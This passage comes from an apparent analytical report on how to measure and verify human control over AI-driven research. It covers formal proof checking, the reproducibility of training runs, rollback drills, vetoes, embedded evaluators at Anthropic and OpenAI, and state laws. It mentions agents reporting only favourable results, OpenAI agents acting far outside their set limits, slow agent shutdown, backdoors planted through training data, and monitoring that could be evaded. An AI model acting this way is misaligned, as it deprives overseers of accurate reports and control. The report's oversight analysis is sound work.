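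Others can also repeat the check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled Anthropic's proof and confirmed that it holds. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's main mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is what they meant, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the intended statement, according to its reference manual. If someone had mistakenly written "for any *n* greater than 2 and less than 2", the statement would be trivially true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short and a tool called comparator confirmed that it matches the one in Lean's public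 library.

The checking software can also fail. In the same month, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. Two parts of Lean gave different results for the same text function. By Lean's logical definition the result was an empty string, but the faster, compiled version returned a non-empty one. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was sound, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiled code. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so this bug does not affect it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and closed the issue within five days.

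The remedy resembles Wheeler's second compiler. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends checking them with comparator, which can run several independently written kernels. A false proof would then pass only by exploiting a bug that all the kernels shared. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one of these kernels, treats mistakes in both theory and code as unavoidable and recommends independent reimplementation as one way to catch them.

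Anthropic later had 1,000 agents prove the theorem again, which took 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them (Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Their proof was one-seventh as long as the original. A rebuilt compiler file one-seventh the size of the original would be a serious warning, but the difference is harmless for a proof because the kernel checks each version separately. The agents started with 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether they could have done all of the work from scratch.

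People know exactly what the 13 million lines establish, because they can read the theorem in one sentence. They don't need to understand the proof to know this, and Buzzard still plans to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Little of AI development has a goal as clear as a theorem. Engineers might be able to state and prove that a permission system never lets an agent delete its own logs, but nobody has found a way to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a statement that a kernel could check.

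### Reproducing code, experiments and training runs

Code is the easiest thing to reproduce at an AI company, because a second team can rebuild it from the same source and run the same tests.

Experiments are harder because their results vary. A training run usually starts from random numbers and goes through its data in a random order, so a second team should expect to reach the same conclusion, not the same score. Suppose that scores on a test vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researchers run the old method once and the new method once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of:

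*√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points*

A one-point improvement could then easily be luck. With eight runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.5 points, so a one-point improvement is much more convincing.

When agents run the experiments, missing records can also hide failed attempts. If an agent tries 20 useless settings, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the agent reports only that one, a second team could run the same script with the same random numbers and get the same score without learning about the other 19 attempts. The team could find them in the agent's logs, but only if the company stored the logs with the result. Running the agent again is no substitute for the logs, because the agent may make different choices or the company may have replaced the model.

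Full training runs are the hardest to reproduce. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so an auditor has to verify that the stated inputs produce it. These inputs include the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware. But even if a developer publishes everything, someone who repeats the run will usually get a slightly different model.

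*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because computers round numbers. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds to 101. Different chips split up long sums in different ways, so they round differently, and the resulting models drift apart as training goes on.

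Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by fixing the order of every addition, the order of the training data and the way the computers draw random numbers. They used this method to train Open-1B, a small language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay a step of its training on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record, bit for bit. But the method costs about five times as much as ordinary training. Partly for this reason, they trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much data as a comparable model, and it does worse on benchmarks.

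Replaying a random sample of steps takes much less computation than replaying them all, but it is a poor way to catch sabotage. Open-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each. If someone had slipped harmful data into 10 of those steps, auditors who replayed 1,000 random steps would have only an 11% chance of finding any of it. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, so they want many volunteers to replay the whole run between them.

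Even a perfect replay shows only that the developer followed the declared recipe. If the training objective rewards deception, a second team that follows the recipe exactly will produce the same deceptive model. A company would probably learn more about human control by asking a second team to reproduce important experiments, including small-scale tests of a new objective, than by paying five times as much for a large training run.

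### Undoing a change

A revert rate shows how often a team undoes changes, but not how fast it could undo a dangerous one. That time has three parts:

*time to undo = time to notice + time to decide + time to restore*

In the slow shutdown that OpenAI disclosed, nearly 90% of the 168-minute delay came after a person was already looking at the agent. Instant detection would have saved only 15 minutes.

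Delays in stopping agents matter more when many work at once. If a team of 1,000 agents, like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, kept running for 150 minutes after someone decided to stop it, the agents would do another 2,500 hours of work. People might then have to find and undo much of it.

Reverting code doesn't repair a model already trained with it, and retraining can take a long time. Suppose faulty data enters a training run on day 30 and the team notices on day 90. If the team has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from day 30 and knows when the problem began, it has to repeat 60 days of training. If it has no usable checkpoint, or can't tell when the data went wrong, it may have to repeat all 90.

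Further training can be a cheaper way to correct the behavior, but the company then has to show that the flaw is gone, and not just rarer in the situations it tested. If the model has already written code or training data for its successor, the company also needs to trace that work. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

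A company can hold drills to test how well it could undo a change. It could tell a team without warning that the model now serving customers is unsafe, and time how long the team takes to restore the previous one. In a harder drill, it could ask a research team to identify the last clean checkpoint in a small training run and retrain from there. The company should report these times separately, because restoring an old model may take minutes, while retraining a new one may take months.

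### Refusing a change

The powers to refuse a merge, halt an agent mid-task and stop a release may belong to different people. For example, an engineer who can block any pull request may have no say over a release, and an executive who can cancel the release may not know how to stop an agent. A government could also veto a risky training run if the law allowed it. A company should therefore record who holds each power, who can overrule them, and whether someone is available to use it at night.

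Some vetoes are automatic. In the experiment with 1,000 agents, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect. No person could have reviewed so many actions in time, so the people in charge depended on the classifier to recognize dangerous ones.

Halting an agent also depends on the agent not resisting or working around the order. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes only how the company wants its models to behave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted far outside the limits set for them, and measuring the share of AI-written code would not have revealed that failure.

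A power that nobody uses is hard to assess. If a company's safety staff have not stopped a release in two years, every release may have been safe, or the staff may have expected executives to overrule them. It helps to count attempts as well as successes:

*share of vetoes honored = vetoes that held ÷ vetoes attempted*

Suppose staff object to 12 changes in a year and nine of the objections (75%) hold. If those nine concern test code and the other three model releases, the staff have no effective veto over releases. The company should therefore report vetoes separately for merges, running agents, training runs and releases. It should also include objections that staff withdrew under pressure, although these are harder to find.

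### Turning these powers into numbers

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results rebuilt | Sampled results that a second team reproduces ÷ results sampled | The company samples easy results or accepts loose matches |
| Time to roll back | Time from the start of an unannounced drill until the old version is working again | Teams rehearse, or the company leaves out its hardest systems |
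| Vetoes honored | Vetoes that held ÷ vetoes attempted, for each kind of decision | Staff don't dare to object, or object only to trivial changes |

All of these measures can get worse while AI's share of the code stays the same, or stay steady while that share rises. They also respond to different failures. Lost records would lower the share of results that a second team can rebuild, but might not slow a rollback. Executives who overruled their safety staff would lower the share of vetoes honored, even if every experiment were reproducible.

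The rebuilt share needs a large enough sample. If a second team reproduces 45 of 50 randomly chosen results, the rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The second team should also work without help from the first. Otherwise it may succeed only because a colleague explained an unwritten step, and that colleague may later leave.

A company could also combine the rebuilt share with another metric, proposed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, that compares how often AI-generated work contains defects under different levels of oversight. Suppose a second team could reproduce 95% of closely supervised results, but only 80% of similar results from agents working with little supervision. That would be evidence that less supervision was making the company's research less reliable. If the two rates were equal, the closer supervision might be preventing few additional errors,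 at least of the kinds that a second team can find.

Drills are probably the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check, because an observer can time one without seeing the company's code. An outsider checking the veto record would need to read internal messages and speak to staff in private, because a dashboard would not show objections that people decided not to raise.

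## What outside evaluators can check, and what access they need

Most measures of human control, unlike a timed drill, depend on records that only the company holds. In late 2026, AI companies began opening some of these records to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR reviewed Anthropic several times that year and saw more in some reviews than in others, so its work shows what difference access makes.

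### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the February 2026 report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

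For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had access to the public documents and a private supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress, the survey questions, and details of how the company followed up with respondents.

Several weaknesses in the survey were visible from its questions alone. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown them all answering "unlikely". The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have encouraged low answers.

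Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Following up only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. METR read summaries of the conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which it expected Anthropic to correct. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this problem.

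METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, a question it has studied in randomized trials with software developers. It also found a gap in the argument. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could become dangerously fast even though no model had fully replaced a researcher.

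METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons other than the survey. Its own tests had found Opus 4.6 too weak, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also asked for measures that would give earlier warning, such as *algorithmic efficiency* (the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power) and spending on AI research. These can change well before a model can replace anyone. Evaluators could use them to see that the work needs more oversight, but not to check whether it is getting any.

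### Low risk, for now

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

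Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That matters because a low rating is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have been unlikely to get one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the method rates a truly low risk as low 95% of the time. If it would also rate a high risk as low 70% of the time, then after a low rating:

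*chance that the risk is high = (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8%*

The rating has barely changed the chance that the risk is high. If the method would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, that chance would fall to about 1%. An outside evaluator can estimate the miss rate by planting known problems, but not by reading a report.

METR had much more access for its November work. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

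*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic might be to doubling its research speed.

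Inside access did not settle how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR used benchmark scores to estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the figure was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

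All of this work concerned speed and risk. METR has not published an estimate of how carefully people at Anthropic review code or of who makes the company's decisions, though some of the same access would help it do so.

### The access evaluators now have

On October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

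These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review of the February risk report and METR's October review, but it did not veto or redact either. For the November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. The next reports will show how narrow the new categories are in practice.

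OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company describes a separate scope for each, and it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The details come mostly from the assessors and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
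- METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it does not regard its access as "employee-like". OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the most likely to be doing OpenAI's research. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

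A restriction on interviews could matter more for measuring human control. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose three engineers say they approve changes to the training objective without reading them. Apollo could check the approval times, but an engineer who approved a change quickly might have read it earlier. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineers had said.

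Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of the published scopes covers authorship, human review or decision-making. OpenAI says assessors may see source code when their evaluation requires it, so a study of code review would mostly need a wider scope rather than a new kind of access.

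### Can a guest be a check?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away.

METR has too few staff to read every change to Anthropic's code, but it can use a random sample to estimate what share a person reviewed. More than 30,000 changes a day were landing in Anthropic's main repository in September. If all six METR staff did nothing but read code, at five minutes a change, they would get through 576 a day, or about 2%. A sample of 400 changes is enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points, as long as METR draws the sample itself.

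Independence from AI companies is harder to achieve. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply access and free use of their models. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, as IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports. These policies remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses, because it could not do this work without access.

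Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR could then say so publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't stop a training run. Apollo Research likewise warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An embedded evaluator can therefore measure whether people at a company can stop a release, but it can't stop one itself.

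### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues (2026) distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an audit lets outsiders be. As Bodkin and colleagues summarize them, the levels range from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4, where the conclusions should hold even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. From AAL-2 upward, auditors need deep access for at least several months. They examine systems, governance, risk management, security and safety processes, and can interview staff to learn how these work in practice.

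By this standard, a review of a single risk report offers little assurance. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic were similar to AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, but covered a narrower subject. Apollo's four months at OpenAI were long enough for AAL-2, but Transluce's six weeks were too short.

The assurance level needed depends on the question. An auditor who trusts the company's records could recalculate an authorship share in days. Finding out whether engineers read what they approve takes interviews and tests. An auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to detect that managers had pressed staff to withdraw their objections, because the people with the evidence might want to hide it.

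Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independence, access and transparency. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the source code or the people who build a system. An evaluator could therefore fully meet the standard without being able to check any measure of human control. Testing the finished model does not replace that access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in.

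### Why the authorship share is hard to verify

To check a company's published share of AI-written code, outside evaluators need access to the code. The company can publish the share without releasing any code, which is among its most closely guarded secrets.

Outside evaluators who have only the published figure can't even check the arithmetic. If they have access to the repository, they can count the merged lines and see whether these include generated files. They can recalculate the AI share if they also have the labels that attribute code to people or AI, but they need logs of the sessions in which the code was written to check whether those labels are right.

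For example, an evaluator draws 400 merged lines at random, each from a different change. The company has labeled 328 of them, or 82%, as AI-written. From the logs, the evaluator finds that AI also wrote 20 of the other 72, so the share in the sample is 87%. With 400 lines, the margin of error is about three points, so the company's labels are missing some AI-written code. Without the logs, the evaluator would have confirmed the 82%.

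Evaluators also need the company to have kept its logs. A company may delete old sessions to save storage or protect privacy, and an evaluator who arrives a year later may then be unable to reconstruct the figure, even if the company cooperates fully.

In a less demanding arrangement for routine checks, the evaluator could write the counting program, watch it run on the company's computers and take away only the totals. The company's code would stay secret, and outsiders would no longer have to trust the company to count correctly.

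### What it would take to check each indicator

A company can shape every indicator, but no single kind of check would reveal all the ways of doing so. In a *spot check*, evaluators compare a random sample of the company's claims with the underlying records. In a *live test*, they stage an event, such as a drill, and observe the result. Spot checks work best when the company might report falsely or selectively. Live tests are better when the records are accurate but people may be following procedures without giving them real attention.

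| Indicator | Records an outsider needs | Who has access today | How the company could shape the result | What could expose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship share | Repository, attribution labels, session logs | Probably METR at Anthropic | Count throwaway scripts or relabel commits | Spot check: trace random lines to the logs |
| Review depth | Comments, approvals and their times | Probably METR at Anthropic; anyone for open-source projects | Encourage trivial comments | Live test: plant harmless faults and see who catches them |
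| Automation level | Task list, work records, grading instructions | Probably METR at Anthropic | Split or drop categories of tasks | Spot check: rate a sample again |
| Decision share | Sign-offs, drafts, agent logs | No announced access | Redefine what counts as a decision | Spot check: look for known launches that are missing from the ledger |
| Comprehension | The work, and time with the people responsible | Nobody | Coach staff | Live test: question them at short notice without AI |
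| Reproduction | Code, data, settings, logs, computing power | No announced access; anyone for Open-1B | Offer results that are easy to repeat | Live test: rerun results that the evaluator picks |
| Rollback | Deployment logs and a drill | No announced access | Rehearse, or leave out difficult systems | Live test: hold an unannounced drill |
| Veto | Objections, internal messages, private interviews | METR at Anthropic, in part | Discourage people from objecting | Spot check: ask random staff what they decided not to raise |

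The access column is based on company announcements, and actual access may be wider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block harmful actions by its models, so METR would have good reason to ask how well those reviews work.

Evaluators need more than read access to run live tests. To plant faults in a codebase, for example, they must be able to change it. Drills also interrupt people's work, so companies may find it easier to share millions of records than to set aside an afternoon for a drill, even though the drill could reveal more about control.

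Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* suggests organizing assessments around specific claims that an evaluator can verify or disprove. "People remain in control of our research" is too vague to test, but an evaluator could test "A person outside the project reads every change to the training objective before it merges," because a single unread change would disprove it.

### What the laws require

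Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

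None of these duties requires a company to measure how much of its research it has automated or how much human review the work gets. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires a company's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and requires the company to send the state summaries of its assessments. The company could include review rates in those summaries, but the law doesn't require it to.

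Incident reports can cover only part of the problem, because reviewers could read less and less for a year without anything happening that a company had to report. When something does go wrong, the report could include who or what approved the change, how long the reviewer spent on it, and how much time passed between the first alert and the shutdown. By comparing reports from many incidents, regulators could see whether human checks were getting weaker.

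A company's promises partly determine what an audit can test. If Illinois's auditors compare a company's conduct with its framework, a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" will give them almost nothing to check. A promise that two people will approve every change to the monitoring software would let them search the repository for exceptions. But this gives a company that fears a bad audit a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum.

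Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes stronger federal rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. The rules would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, describes this kind of speed limit as a way to make sure humans stay in the loop.

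Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a company had observed a waiting period before putting a new model to work, since access logs would show when the model started. But a waiting period doesn't ensure that people use the time to study the model. If a company finished a model on March 1 and waited 90 days, the model could begin to write, review and approve the code for its successor on May 30, even if the staff had spent the 90 days on something else. Evaluators inside the company could find out how the staff had used the time, provided that the evaluators' mandate included human review.

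### Confidential reports or public ones?

The committee had asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November assessment. In a letter, White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report, even to the committee, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

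There are serious reasons for the refusal. If Anthropic published exactly how AI had doubled its speed, competitors could copy the method, and people would have less time to adapt. Publishing details of monitoring could help someone evade it. Confidentiality can also help staff keep honest records, since they may be less willing to write down that they approved something without reading it if a newspaper could print it.

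Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Governments could then publish industry-wide averages, but with so few companies, averages only partly protect secrets. If three companies report and the published average is 60%, a company at 80% can work out that its two rivals average 50%.

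But confidential reports help only if their recipients can understand and act on them. METR found the missing survey answer because it had private details. If an evaluator with that access overlooks such an error, people without access can't correct it. Publication lets people with different expertise and no ties to the company examine the same evidence. It also lets them compare companies, which a team embedded at one company can't do.

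Companies could publish much of the information that matters for human control without helping competitors. A rival would learn little about building a better model from the share of changes that a person reviewed, the median time to roll back a model or the number of vetoes that executives overruled. Companies could publish these figures with exact definitions and give evaluators and regulators the records behind them. They have a much stronger case for keeping training methods, unreleased research and security weaknesses secret.

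When a company redacts a report, the evaluator could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the full version. If the company released the full report later, when its secrets had lost their value, anyone could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changit.
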